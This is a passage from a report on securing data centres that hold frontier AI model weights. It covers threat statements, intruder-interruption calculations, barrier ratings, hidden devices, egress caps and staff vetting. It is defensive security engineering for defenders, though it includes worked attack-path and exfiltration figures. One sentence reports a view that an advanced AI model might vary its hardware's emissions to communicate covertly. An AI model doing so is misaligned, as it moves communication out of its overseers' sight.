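It also matters which state is attacking, and where. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign country was trying to copy the weights in secret. It warned that companies would find it significantly harder to protect the weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Such a service may be able to order the landlord to let it in.

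A usable security target specifies the attacker's size and equipment, the outcome to prevent, and a measure with a pass mark. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which keeps the five operational capacities, similarly asks what protection a given secret would need against a given attacker. Nuclear regulators have long experience of defining the attacker.

### How regulators describe an attacker

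The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how governments, regulators and operators should produce a design basis threat, a document that describes the intentions and capabilities of potential adversaries. The method covers both computer and physical security.

The government's intelligence and police services usually begin by assessing who might attack and what they can do. Officials discard irrelevant threats and combine the rest into a composite attacker, which need not match any real group. They then decide, as a matter of policy, how much of this threat operators must handle, and the state remains responsible for the rest. The composite has a group size, weapons, tools, vehicles, technical skills, knowledge of the site, inside help, aims, tactics and an attitude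 to risk. Attitude to risk is included because people who give up when an alarm sounds call for different defences from people who are prepared to die.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 73.1 publicly describes part of the threat that the most sensitive civilian nuclear sites must withstand. It defines separate threats for sabotage and for theft of weapons-usable material, a distinction that would also suit a site holding model weights. The attackers are well trained, dedicated and willing to kill or be killed, and they know enough to find the equipment they need. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and they can split up and use several entrances. An insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the attack. The rule also covers vehicle bombs, insiders acting alone and cyberattacks. It omits the number of attackers and the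 detailed limits on their equipment, which the commission gives to operators in restricted documents. Under a separate rule, operators do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States.

The US government uses a more flexible system for federal office buildings. The Interagency Security Committee, created after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, keeps a restricted design basis threat that covers a list of undesirable events, such as forced entry or a vehicle bomb. Each building gets a security level from I to V, based mainly on its mission, symbolic value, population and size, and on the threats to its tenants. The agencies in the building choose protection to match, or document a risk and accept it. This suits thousands of dissimilar buildings, but the option to accept a risk would be dangerous for an asset that nobody can recover once it is stolen.

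Neither system guarantees that the attacker it describes resembles a real one. Analysts work partly from past attacks, so they can miss a new method. Cost can also influence the description. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its description of the threat after the September 2001 attacks. Staff had removed some weapons from the draft after the industry objected, and the auditors thought this made it look as if the commission had considered what companies could afford to defend against rather than what terrorists might bring.

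An AI developer that writes its own threat statement faces the same temptation, but has no regulator to push back. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), data centres lack the formal critical infrastructure designation that would bring federal coordination and security standards, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them. A company can hire former intelligence staff, but it cannot see current intelligence unless a government shares it.

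### An invented threat statement

The following example shows how such a statement might look for a single-tenant site that stores and runs a frontier model. All its figures are invented, and a real statement would be secret.

The site must stop anyone from taking a readable copy of the model's weights or the keys that decrypt them, and from altering the model or its machines without the owner's knowledge.

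**Sponsor.** A foreign intelligence service runs the operation with OC5-level resources. It has prepared for two years and has the building plans, the guards' timetable and every published standard the site follows.

**Limits.** The government is responsible for missiles, military drones and attacks by regular armed forces.

| Entry | Attacker | Aim and willingness to be seen | Measurable target |
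|---|---|---|---|
| Covert entry | Four trained people with hand tools and false badges; an employee has given them information | Copy the weights and leave no trace; they retreat if anyone notices them | Guards stop the team before it touches a machine that holds weights, in at least 95% of attempts |
| Recruited insider | One technician or guard with valid access, under bribery or threat, with expert advice from outside | Take out weights or keys and keep the job; no violence | No employee can reach readable weights or keys alone; exit checks catch at least 95% of test drives |
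| Hidden device | One pocket-sized device that a visitor or contractor leaves behind; it may stay silent for months | Record or transmit data; whoever placed it has gone | Searchers find at least 90% of test devices within seven days; none can reach a key |
| Altered equipment | A service that has had a delivery for 72 hours and altered one machine in 500; the machine passes ordinary tests | Create a lasting way in; nobody visits the site | Inspectors find at least 90% of altered test machines before anyone connects them |
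| Armed raid | Eight people in two groups with automatic weapons, breaching explosives and two vehicles; one insider disables an alarm | Seize the weights or destroy the machines; willing to kill and be seen | Responders stop the raiders before they reach the weights in at least 90% of modelled attacks; staff can make the keys unusable within 60 seconds |

Each entry needs its own target because a site can do well on one and badly on another, and a single overall rating would hide such gaps. For example, thick walls do not stop a technician with a valid badge, and searching deliveries does not slow down people with explosives.

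The target limits how long a device can stay near the weights but requires that no device can ever reach a key, because a key is much smaller and so can be stolen much faster. At 1 megabyte a second, a hidden device would send about 0.6 terabytes in seven days, less than a third of a 2-terabyte model. It would send a key in a fraction of a second, before any search could find the device.

Meeting the entry on altered equipment through inspection can mean checking most of a delivery. If one machine in a delivery of 500 has been altered, an inspector who opens 25 has a 5% chance of picking it. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the site must check at least 450 machines, even if the inspector never overlooks an alteration. A buyer who sees this figure early may decide to control the delivery route instead.

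A pass mark should also be checkable. To be 95% confident from trials alone that guards succeed at least 95% of the time, a site would need them to stop 59 mock attacks in a row. Few operators will stage that many, so most will have to combine fewer exercises with measurements of doors, alarms and travel times.

Other figures are choices that the data cannot settle. The statement assumes one recruited insider, but two working together could defeat a rule that nobody may be alone with the weights. RAND scores bribery at 5 for OC5 against a weakly protected company, so two recruits are conceivable, but planning for them would mean more staff on every task and more people to vet. Assuming eight raiders rather than twelve is also a judgement. Writing the numbers down lets the owner, the insurer and the government argue about them before the site is built. Thiergart and colleagues focused their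 first draft on measures with long lead times, including construction, because a company cannot add them at short notice.

Listing attackers one by one can leave out attacks that combine them. RAND acknowledges that its scores treat attack vectors in isolation, although capable attackers combine them. The invented raid includes an insider for this reason, and a fuller statement would also include an attack that uses both a hidden device and altered equipment.

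### Starting from the losses

Some engineers think it is a mistake to begin with the attacker. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides on an MIT website, Comer and Young treat threat-first work as tactics and argue that strategy should begin with goals and losses. Their method comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use to study how accidents arise from the way a whole system is organised. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) adapted this thinking to security by shifting the focus from the threat as the immediate cause of a loss to the structure that let the system become vulnerable.

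Suppose the owner names a loss, such as a readable copy of the weights leaving its control. An analyst then looks for states of the site that could lead to this loss, such as one person standing outside the protected area with an unwiped drive, and for decisions that could lead to those states. A supervisor might release a failed drive for disposal before it has been wiped, or because a record wrongly shows that it has. The analyst therefore sets a constraint that no drive may leave the room in one piece. This rule works against spies, thieves and honest mistakes, and the analyst can write it without estimating how many attackers would come.

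Comer and Young started with a generic design and the steps a data centre has to perform, and removed every feature and step they could. They then defined how the remaining parts must behave and repeated the process in more detail. Their final design tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software without networking, uses custom equipment, restricts what anyone can bring in, and has very few people on the premises. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

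The presenters also report that the approach let executives agree on a strategy in two days rather than two months. They do not explain in the slides how they measured this, and the praise they quote comes from an unnamed executive. They add that the detailed work needs subject experts and that departures from the standard method need a facilitator.

Threat-first planning tends to miss problems that this method finds. A designer who starts with a list of attackers adds a defence for each, but may never ask whether the building needs so many visitors or why failed drives have to leave it. The designer may also overlook accidents and unforeseen attacks.

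The loss-first method is poorly suited to setting quantities. It can establish that no intruder may reach the weights before the guards do, but not whether the door must hold for three minutes or thirty. To settle that, somebody still has to decide what tools the intruder brings. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), a study of software updates for cars, notes that the security version of STPA offered no guidance on identifying causes specific to security, a gap that a later variant tried to fill. Comer and Young also keep the attacker in their analysis, since they define their task as protecting an AI data centre against a nation-state.

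Removing features also limits what a site can do. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centers has similar constraints, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A developer that trains new models and changes its software every day could not work under these constraints.

The two methods work together if the owner uses them in order. Loss-first analysis is most valuable before anyone draws up the building's plans, when leaving out a door costs nothing. The owner then uses the threat statement to decide how strong the remaining parts must be. In the invented statement, a smaller staff would leave fewer people to recruit, and tighter limits on incoming goods would give fewer chances to plant a device or deliver an altered machine. The armed raid would hardly change, except that an almost empty building would have fewer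 people to raise the alarm.

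## Calculating whether an intruder would be stopped in time

Once a threat statement gives the number of attackers and their tools, an engineer can estimate how long the attackers would need to reach the weights and escape, and compare that with how long the guards would need to reach them. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, developed the usual method for nuclear sites. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes an early version that ran on a hand-held programmable calculator, and *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001), a textbook for security engineers, has a chapter on the method. The arithmetic does not depend on what the site protects, so it also works for drives that hold model weights.

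### The intruder's clock and the guards' clock

The analysis starts with a path, which is the route an attacker takes from outside the site to the target. A thief's path also includes the way out, while a saboteur's can end at the target. The engineer divides the path into tasks, such as crossing open ground or breaking through a door. For each task, the engineer estimates how long it takes and the probability that the site detects the attacker there.

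The guards' response time runs from the alarm until they can confront the intruder. In an invented example, an operator takes 20 seconds to check a camera and 20 to call the guards, who then need 80 seconds to collect their equipment and 120 to get into position, for a total of 240 seconds.

An alarm can stop a theft only if the intruder's remaining tasks will take longer than the response. The last point on the path where this holds is the critical detection point. Alarms after it may still help the police investigate. A well-informed attacker will therefore move quietly up to that point and as fast as possible afterwards. To counter this, the designer should put good sensors far out and strong barriers close to the weights.

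Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, defines effectiveness as the product of two probabilities:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that, before the attackers finish, enough guards arrive to make them stop and fight. Neutralisation means that the guards then win. Analysts estimate the probability of neutralisation from the numbers, weapons and arrival times on both sides, using methods ranging from expert opinion to mock battles.

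The course counts attackers who flee as neutralised. A data centre needs a stricter definition, because an attacker who flees with a readable copy of the weights has succeeded.

### The EASI formula

EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It gives the probability of interruption for one path. According to *EASI Model*, an appendix to the second edition of Garcia's textbook, the calculation for a single sensor uses three quantities:

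- P(D), the probability that the sensor detects the intruder;
- P(C), the probability that the alarm reaches the response force;
- P(R|A), the probability that the force arrives in time, given an alarm at that point.

With one sensor, the probability of interruption is P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A). With several, the engineer works out the chance that each sensor is the first to detect the intruder, and adds up the results:

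P(I) = sum over all sensors i of [(1 − P(D₁)) × … × (1 − P(Dᵢ₋₁))] × P(Dᵢ) × P(Cᵢ) × P(R|Aᵢ)

The part in square brackets is the probability that every earlier sensor missed the intruder. For the first sensor it equals 1.

If the engineer treats all times as fixed, P(R|A) is 1 for sensors up to the critical detection point and 0 after it. If the probability of communication, P(C), is also the same for every sensor, the formula simplifies to P(C) multiplied by the probability that at least one sensor up to that point detects the intruder. Sandia's course used fixed times and left out P(C). The full EASI model includes P(C) and treats delay and response times as uncertain.

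P(D) has two parts, because an alarm counts as detection only if someone recognises it as real. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides, multiplies the probability that the sensor triggers an alarm by the probability that staff assess the alarm correctly. If both are 0.95, P(D) is about 0.9. The slides also include the rate of nuisance alarms, which wind, animals and faulty equipment can cause. Guards who have dismissed many nuisance alarms in a night are more likely to dismiss a real one.

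### How a barrier gets its minutes

The task time for a door or wall should come from a test in which people try to break through it. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for doors, walls, fences, cabinets and similar products, gives each product a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, specifies the tools and the number of attackers, which is one for A to E and two for F to H. The number is the minimum delay in minutes, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. A door rated F5 withstood two people with the F tools for at least five minutes.

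The testers count only the time when someone is using a tool on the product, and stop the clock for rests, tool changes and inspections. A real attack on the same door with the same tools would probably take somewhat longer, so the rating is a cautious value for the calculation. But attackers who have bought the same model of door and rehearsed on it could be faster than the testers.

A rating applies only under the conditions of the test. LPS 1175 excludes explosives, vehicle impact, gunfire, chemical attack and thermal shock, as well as climbing over or tunnelling under a free-standing barrier. The testers also assume that the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the product, so a strong door in a plasterboard partition will not delay an intruder for its rated time. If an electronic lock releases when the power fails, BRE Global treats the door as merely latched, with no resistance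 to intruders.

High ratings against strong tools are hard to reach with one product. BRE Global expects buyers who want ten minutes of delay against the F tools to install two F5 barriers more often than one F10. Two barriers also give the site a second place to detect the intruder.

The UK government's NPSA tests products against its own Manual Forced Entry Standard and grades those it considers suitable for government and other sensitive sites as BASE, ENHANCED or HIGH. It has a separate standard for barriers that delay marauding terrorists, with five levels from BASIC to EXPERT. NPSA warns that this standard does not cover how easily people can lock the barrier or unlock it to escape. Delay times measured under different schemes are not interchangeable, because the testers use different tools. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* includes an overview of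 the tool sets for LPS 1175 and the European standard EN 1627.

### A raid for the drives

The figures in the following example are all invented. A small team wants to steal drives that hold readable weights. The team has power tools but no explosives, and does not mind setting off alarms. It crosses the open ground inside the fence, forces the building door and the hall door, breaks open a rack, takes the drives and leaves.

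In the original design, the whole raid takes 360 seconds. The site has no guards who can intervene, and the police need 900 seconds to arrive. Even if a camera detects the team at the fence and an operator calls at once, the police arrive nine minutes after the raiders leave. The probability of interruption is about zero, and better cameras would not raise it.

The owner therefore installs two doors that each withstand these tools for 180 seconds, and stations a response force on site that can be in position within 240 seconds.

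| Task | Original time | Time after redesign | Time left when the task begins, after redesign | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross open ground from the fence | 30 s | 30 s | 600 s | 0.5 |
| Force the building door | 60 s | 180 s | 570 s | 0.9 |
| Force the hall door | 60 s | 180 s | 390 s | 0.9 |
| Open the rack and remove drives | 150 s | 150 s | 210 s | Not counted |
| Leave the site | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s | Not counted |
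| Total | 360 s | 600 s | | |

An alarm at the start of the attack on the hall door leaves 390 seconds, which is 150 more than the guards need. An alarm at the rack leaves 210 seconds, so the guards would arrive 30 seconds too late. The hall door is therefore the critical detection point, and sensors at the fence and the two doors count towards timely detection.

The probability that all three miss the raiders is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005. If an alarm has a 0.95 chance of reaching the guards, the probability of interruption is (1 − 0.005) × 0.95, or about 0.95. If the guards win 80% of the confrontations, effectiveness is 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.76.

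This calculation assumes that the door sensors react when the raiders start work on the door, as a vibration sensor might. A simple contact switch reacts only when the door opens. At the hall door, that would leave 210 seconds, which is not enough time to respond, and the probability of interruption would drop to about 0.90.

The result also shows where more money would help. A perfect sensor at the fence would raise the probability of interruption by less than half a percentage point, because sensors at the doors detect nearly everyone the fence misses. Raising the probability of communication from 0.95 to 0.99 would add about four percentage points. The weakest factor is neutralisation, which depends on the guards' number, training and weapons, and on what the law allows them to do. For the system to reach 90% effectiveness without better communication, the guards would have to win about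 95% of confrontations.

The analyst must also choose the point at which the intruder succeeds. The invented threat statement in the previous section required guards to stop an armed raid before anyone reached the weights. By that standard, the raiders succeed when they get through the hall door, after 390 seconds. An alarm at the start of the attack on that door then leaves guards only 180 seconds, which is too short for the alarm to count, and effectiveness falls from 0.76 to 0.72. This stricter end point makes sense if the raiders could send a decryption key out by radio, since they would not need to leave the building. It also makes sense if they only want to destroy the machines, which could take far less than 150 seconds.

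### Slower guards and uncertain times

A small change in response time may make a large difference to the probability of interruption or none. At 300 seconds, the guards are a minute slower but still reach the raiders in time after an alarm at the hall door. At 420 seconds, that alarm comes too late, and the probability falls to about 0.90. At 580 seconds, only an alarm at the fence comes early enough. The fence detects only half of all raids, so the probability falls to about 0.48.

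Delay and response times vary, and treating them as fixed hides how narrow some of these margins are. The full EASI model gives each time a mean and a standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution. P(R|A) is then the probability that the remaining tasks take longer than the response. The last column of the next table shows the example recalculated with each standard deviation set to 30% of the mean, which is also an invented figure.

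| Mean response time | Alarms early enough on average | Interruption with fixed times | Interruption with variable times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | Fence, building door, hall door | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 300 s | Fence, building door, hall door | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 420 s | Fence, building door | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 580 s | Fence | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 900 s | None | 0 | 0.12 |

When the guards respond in 240 seconds, the margin is large enough that variation hardly matters. At 420 seconds, fixed times overstate the result by 11 percentage points, because the guards often arrive later than average or the doors fail sooner. The 0.12 in the last row comes from lucky cases where the police arrive much sooner than usual, so an owner should not rely on it.

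Variation also moves the critical point on the path towards the fence when the guards are slow and towards the rack when they are quick. Designers should therefore look for a comfortable margin as well as a high probability of interruption. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, worked on a formula for interruption that includes uncertainty and variability, and argued that such estimates could lead to better protection.

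### Five minutes or fifteen

Rules can also set a response time without calculating how long an intruder would need. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a US government room or building accredited for intelligence material under ICD 705. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sets alarm response times of 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in approved containers when they leave, and five minutes for open storage, where material can remain outside the containers. Thiergart and colleagues use both figures in the draft SL5 standard.

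In the redesigned site, a five-minute response is fast enough, because the guards arrive within 300 seconds and an alarm at the hall door leaves them 390. A 15-minute police response would meet the rule for closed storage, but the raid takes only ten minutes, so the police would arrive five minutes after the raiders had left.

The owner could make a 15-minute (900-second) response useful by making the raid take longer. If each door lasted six minutes, an alarm at the building door would leave 930 seconds for the police to arrive, and the probability of interruption would be about 0.90, assuming fixed delay and response times. This probability does not include whether the police could stop the team once they arrived.

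The American rule has an exception that matters for data centres. The limit for open storage rises from five minutes to 15 if the facility has "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make it more likely that someone detects intruders before they get in. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify if the accrediting official agrees. *ICS 705-1*, the standard behind the specifications, also permits lighter construction at sites inside the United States that have these layers.

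The example site has a fence, so with a controlled gate it could probably qualify for a 15-minute guard response, even for open storage. But the fence adds only a 50% chance of detection and 30 seconds of delay, which cannot make up for guards arriving ten minutes later. The draft SL5 standard appears stricter here, because it requires outer layers and still allows only five minutes for open storage.

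Running servers are more like open storage than closed storage, because staff cannot lock an accelerator in a safe while it is computing with unencrypted weights, as they could a document at the end of the day. An ordinary server rack is not an approved container, and the shielded racks in the SL5 draft are meant to contain signals, not resist tools. A spare drive in an approved safe is more like closed storage, and arguably so is a switched-off machine with encrypted drives and the key kept elsewhere.

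Another ICD 705 category, continuous operation, applies to rooms that cleared people occupy around the clock. It may not cover a server hall, which can be empty for hours while the machines run. Outside the United States, the specifications set a five-minute response for continuous-operation rooms too.

The government's response times make more sense given the purpose of a SCIF. The specifications are meant to prevent eavesdropping and accidental disclosure and to detect unauthorised entry. For closed storage without discussion areas in the United States, they do not require any resistance to forced entry. Detection is valuable to an intelligence agency even if the intruder escapes, because the agency can change its codes or withdraw an agent, but an AI developer has no such remedy for stolen weights.

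For some overseas facilities, the specifications do set delay and response times together. Open storage in countries with lower technical threats, for instance, must have walls that resist forced entry for five minutes and responders who arrive within five. This works best if the alarm sounds when the attackers start on the wall. A motion detector inside the room would react only after they had broken through, so the guards would have only the time the attackers need to collect the material and leave.

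For a site that holds weights, the better requirement is that an intruder's remaining tasks after the last reliable alarm take longer than the response, by a stated margin. Five minutes is a sensible starting value for the response time, but it is too long if the door would hold for only one minute.

### Where the estimate can mislead

The formula multiplies together each sensor's chance of missing the intruder, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Sensors at one site often share a power supply, a network and an operator. Suppose that in one raid out of twenty, a shared fault or a helper at the alarm console disables all of them. The chance that no sensor detects the intruder in time rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Adding a fourth sensor on the same network would hardly help, because the same fault or helper would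 disable it too.

Attackers may also cut or jam the communications. If they reduce the chance that an alarm reaches the guards from 0.95 to 0.5, effectiveness in the example falls from 0.76 to about 0.40, even though every door and sensor works perfectly. EASI is cautious in one respect: it counts the defence as having failed if the first alarm doesn't get through, even though a later one might. If each alarm had an independent 95% chance of getting through, the probability of interruption would be about 0.99. These results support having separate routes from the sensors to the guards, and guards who act when the line goes dead.

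An attack on the alarm computers can defeat detection and communication together. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, compared two methods of modelling how computer systems and physical protection affect each other, because security equipment increasingly depended on computers. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025, covers some aspects of combined attacks but leaves the assessment of computer security to other guides. A data centre owner therefore needs assessments of both physical and computer security, and someone has to check that the network team's assumptions match those of the physical security team.

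Checking only one path can also miss a weaker one. Suppose the redesigned site's loading bay has a shutter that takes 60 seconds to break through and a sensor that detects half of all attacks on the shutter. A wall without sensors separates the bay from the server hall and takes another 60 seconds to break through. The guards could still arrive in time after an alarm at the fence or the shutter, but the chance of at least one such alarm is only 75%. Effectiveness on this path is 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.57.

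Raiders who have studied the building will use the loading bay, so the site's effectiveness is 0.57, whatever the owner spent on the other doors. Sandia's course therefore used the lowest value among all paths. It taught students to draw the site as a set of layers around the target, list every way through each layer, and have a program rank the paths. The program can only rank paths that someone has entered, so the results will omit a duct that was left off the drawing.

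The input values are often the least certain part of the calculation. Sandia's program had a library of typical delays and detection probabilities, but the course insisted that analysts use values from their own site. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticise the traditional practice of adding up task times while largely ignoring uncertainty, complexity and the efficiency people lose when they do several tasks in a row. Tired attackers with blunt tools may take longer at the second door than a test suggests, so a simple sum can also underestimate the delay. Site trials and exercises can replace many of the guesses, and the IAEA provides sample test plans for fence delay, communications and response time.

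Even with good inputs, multiplying the probabilities of interruption and neutralisation gives only a rough estimate. The two are connected, because guards who arrive one by one with seconds to spare are less likely to win than guards who have had time to take up positions. In its 2007 course, Sandia taught a shortcut for calculating effectiveness directly from a path model, because simulation was impractical in a classroom, but called the shortcut "now-discredited". By then, analysts were expected to turn the path into a detailed scenario of each attacker's actions over time and simulate the fight. The shortcut is still useful for comparing early designs, when moving a door only means changing a drawing, but nobody should present 0.76 as the measured performance of a finished site.

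All of these estimates depend on the intruder triggering an alarm. If every P(D) is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of interrupting the intruder, no matter how long the doors hold or how quickly the guards respond. Someone with a valid badge can open the doors in seconds without setting off an alarm, and an altered server can arrive through the loading bay with the right paperwork. Against espionage, NPSA recommends barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, and does not rely on delay.

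## Insiders, hidden devices and tampered hardware

A technician who copies weights during a routine repair sets off no alarm, so the owner has no response time to compare with the length of the attack. The owner instead has to estimate the dwell time, which is how long covert access goes unnoticed, and how much data can leave in that time. The Foundation for American Innovation advises AI developers to allow for long dwell times in their response plans for incidents such as weight theft.

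### Access without an alarm

A foreign intelligence service might bribe or threaten a technician who already has a badge and a reason to open servers. The technician may need only a few minutes alone with a machine, and has another chance every working day. If the technician can get to readable model weights, one drive can hold all of them, so the site has to prevent the theft rather than try to cut it short.

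A hidden device stays behind after the person who planted it has left. It can transmit data by radio or record it for someone to collect. To steal model weights, the device has to remain for some time at a point where they pass unencrypted, but it can capture an encryption key in a moment.

The dwell time of equipment altered before delivery starts when staff install it. The Soviet operation against American embassy typewriters lasted about eight years, long enough for a device sending 1 megabit a second to transmit a 2-terabyte model more than 15 times.

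Equipment leaks electromagnetic, power-line and acoustic signals, known as compromising emanations when they reveal sensitive information. An attacker can pick them up from outside the building, leaving nothing inside for a search to find. Thiergart and colleagues think states can extract sensitive information from electromagnetic emissions, and that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's emissions to communicate covertly. They do not estimate how much an AI accelerator leaks. Even a slow leak could expose a cryptographic key, but extracting a whole model would require a fast leak or a very long one. The main defence is shielding, which has to be part of the building's design.

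### A hidden device and a monthly sweep

Suppose a hidden device transmits readable weights over its own radio at 1 megabit a second, an eighth of the rate in earlier examples. Every 30 days, staff search for hidden devices and altered equipment, which is called a technical sweep. Each sweep has a 0.5 chance of finding the device. All these figures are invented.

If the device is equally likely to arrive on any day, the next sweep is 15 days away on average. Staff need two sweeps on average to find the device, and the extra sweep adds 30 days. In general:

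mean dwell time = interval between sweeps × (1 / chance of detection per sweep − 1/2)

Here that is 30 × (2 − 0.5), or 45 days. At 10.8 gigabytes a day, the device sends about 486 gigabytes in that time, roughly a quarter of a 2-terabyte model.

The mean does not tell the owner how likely the attacker is to get the whole model. A full copy takes about 185 days, and staff carry out at least six sweeps in that time. The device survives six sweeps with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 0.016. Less effective sweeps give much worse results:

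| Chance that one sweep finds the device | Mean dwell time | Data sent in that time | Chance of surviving six sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 days | 486 GB | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 85 days | 918 GB | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 285 days | 3,078 GB | 0.53 |

Even the best of these programmes would miss the target in the invented threat statement, which requires searchers to find 90% of test devices within seven days. A monthly sweep has a 7 in 30 chance of falling within a device's first seven days, and it then finds the device half the time, so it would find about 12% of devices by the deadline. Daily checks could meet the target if each had a 28% chance of finding a device.

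The calculation assumes that the device transmits at a steady rate. A device eight times faster would finish in 23 days, so one planted just after a sweep would send everything before the next one. Unpredictable sweep dates make this harder to plan.

It also assumes that the sweeps are independent, so a device that survived one is no more likely to survive the next. Suppose instead that the sweepers' equipment always finds half of all devices and never finds the other half. A single sweep still has a 0.5 chance of finding a given device, but the device's chance of surviving six sweeps is now 0.5 rather than 0.016. A site should therefore vary its sweep methods and teams.

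Coordinating sweeps can also make them more effective than planning each one independently. Opening 2,000 servers for 15 minutes each would take 500 working hours, so a sweep team may open only a quarter of them at a time. Assuming the team recognises any device it sees, an altered server has a 32% chance of escaping four sweeps if the team picks servers at random each time, but no chance if it opens a different quarter each time.

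An owner can calculate a dwell time only after measuring how often the sweepers find planted test devices. The tests should use several types of device, including silent ones, because a server hall is full of electronics that transmit and make noise.

### Limiting what can leave over the network

An owner can also limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues put the machines that work directly with a protected model in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network with no outside connections. They want hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt.

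A cap of about 6.3 kilobytes a second would make a 2-terabyte model take ten years to leave (again, the ten-year target is invented). That is roughly a thousand English words a second for the whole enclave, which could be enough for a research group but not for a public service with millions of users. The draft SL5 standard does not set a threshold, and it acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. To save capacity, it suggests moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

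A cap also creates work for the building's guards, because larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which someone must carry and which could be stolen. The cap may rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative, exchanging training updates once a day on physical media.

A network cap does not affect a device with its own radio, because it does not use the site's network. The site can stop such a device only by blocking its signal with shielding or by finding it. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones, the hardened areas that hold any system with a network path to protected information, but a spy will ignore the ban. Shielding does not stop someone from retrieving a device that only records, so the site also needs searches at the exit.

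### American and Chinese tenants in one building

Attackers can arrange covert access more easily if they rent space in the data centre. In the Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies are renting space in the same data centres. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman is a law student who has worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

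According to Shah and Feldman, colocation sites make up more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. An American developer's servers could stand one rack away from those of a Chinese company subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Staff swap servers constantly, and many of the technicians are local contractors on short assignments. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could easily get around keycards, cameras and logs to plant a device or replace a component. They think the risk is greater abroad, where US regulators have no jurisdiction. American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in Southeast Asia, and landlords rarely disclose who else is renting.

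The article gives good evidence that tenants and technicians have opportunities to tamper with a neighbour's equipment, but almost none that any have done so. Shah and Feldman name no case of such tampering, and no building that a US AI developer shares with a Chinese company. In their opening example, US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024 because they feared surveillance. The case shows that the government worries about Chinese-owned sites near sensitive ones, but did not involve tampering with servers in a shared hall. Shah and Feldman also report no test of how easily someone could get around the safeguards.

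Their figures also suggest that colocation is more common at small sites than large ones, since so many buildings hold only a fifth of the capacity. Developers probably rarely train a frontier model one rack away from a Chinese tenant, because a large training run can fill whole halls. A developer that rents a few racks abroad to run a finished model for local customers is more exposed, and those racks hold the same weights.

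Shah and Feldman recommend that companies handling frontier AI find out who their neighbours are. This check is cheap and worth writing into a lease, but it identifies only tenants who rent under their own names. An intelligence service could use a front company or recruit a contractor who works for the landlord. A developer therefore gains more from a locked hall of its own, with its own technicians, than from a list of tenants.

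The article also calls for US standards on access, staff screening and hardware vetting in buildings that house sensitive AI projects. A January 2025 rule would have required developers to keep model weights on servers that held no other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. They add that the Trump administration shelved a draft restriction on selling Chinese equipment to US data centres in early 2026.

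### Vetting, and how far a company can take it

Vetting should keep unsuitable people away from the machines. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on the access it gives to protected models and critical systems.

| Level | Checks | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form, modelled on the one for US security clearances | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
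| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus verified interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Special rules for people with custody of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

They call private vetting inherently limited. A company can use only sources lawfully open to it, so it cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's undeclared contacts. They leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 or whether the government has to help, for example through information sharing or classified contracts. They also have not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under the laws of states such as California and Illinois.

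A check also reveals little about what a person will do later. The SL5 draft calls for repeat screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, so a custodian recruited by a foreign service the day after a check could work for over a year before the next one. Continuous monitoring is meant to fill this gap. A NIST commentary in the draft cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow signs such as disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues. Watching for these signs is more likely to reveal an employee with a grievance than one under blackmail, who has reason to seem content.

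NPSA treats pre-employment screening as only one of seven elements of personnel security. The others include leadership, insider risk assessment, ongoing checks, investigation and discipline, and security culture.

### Pairs and escorts

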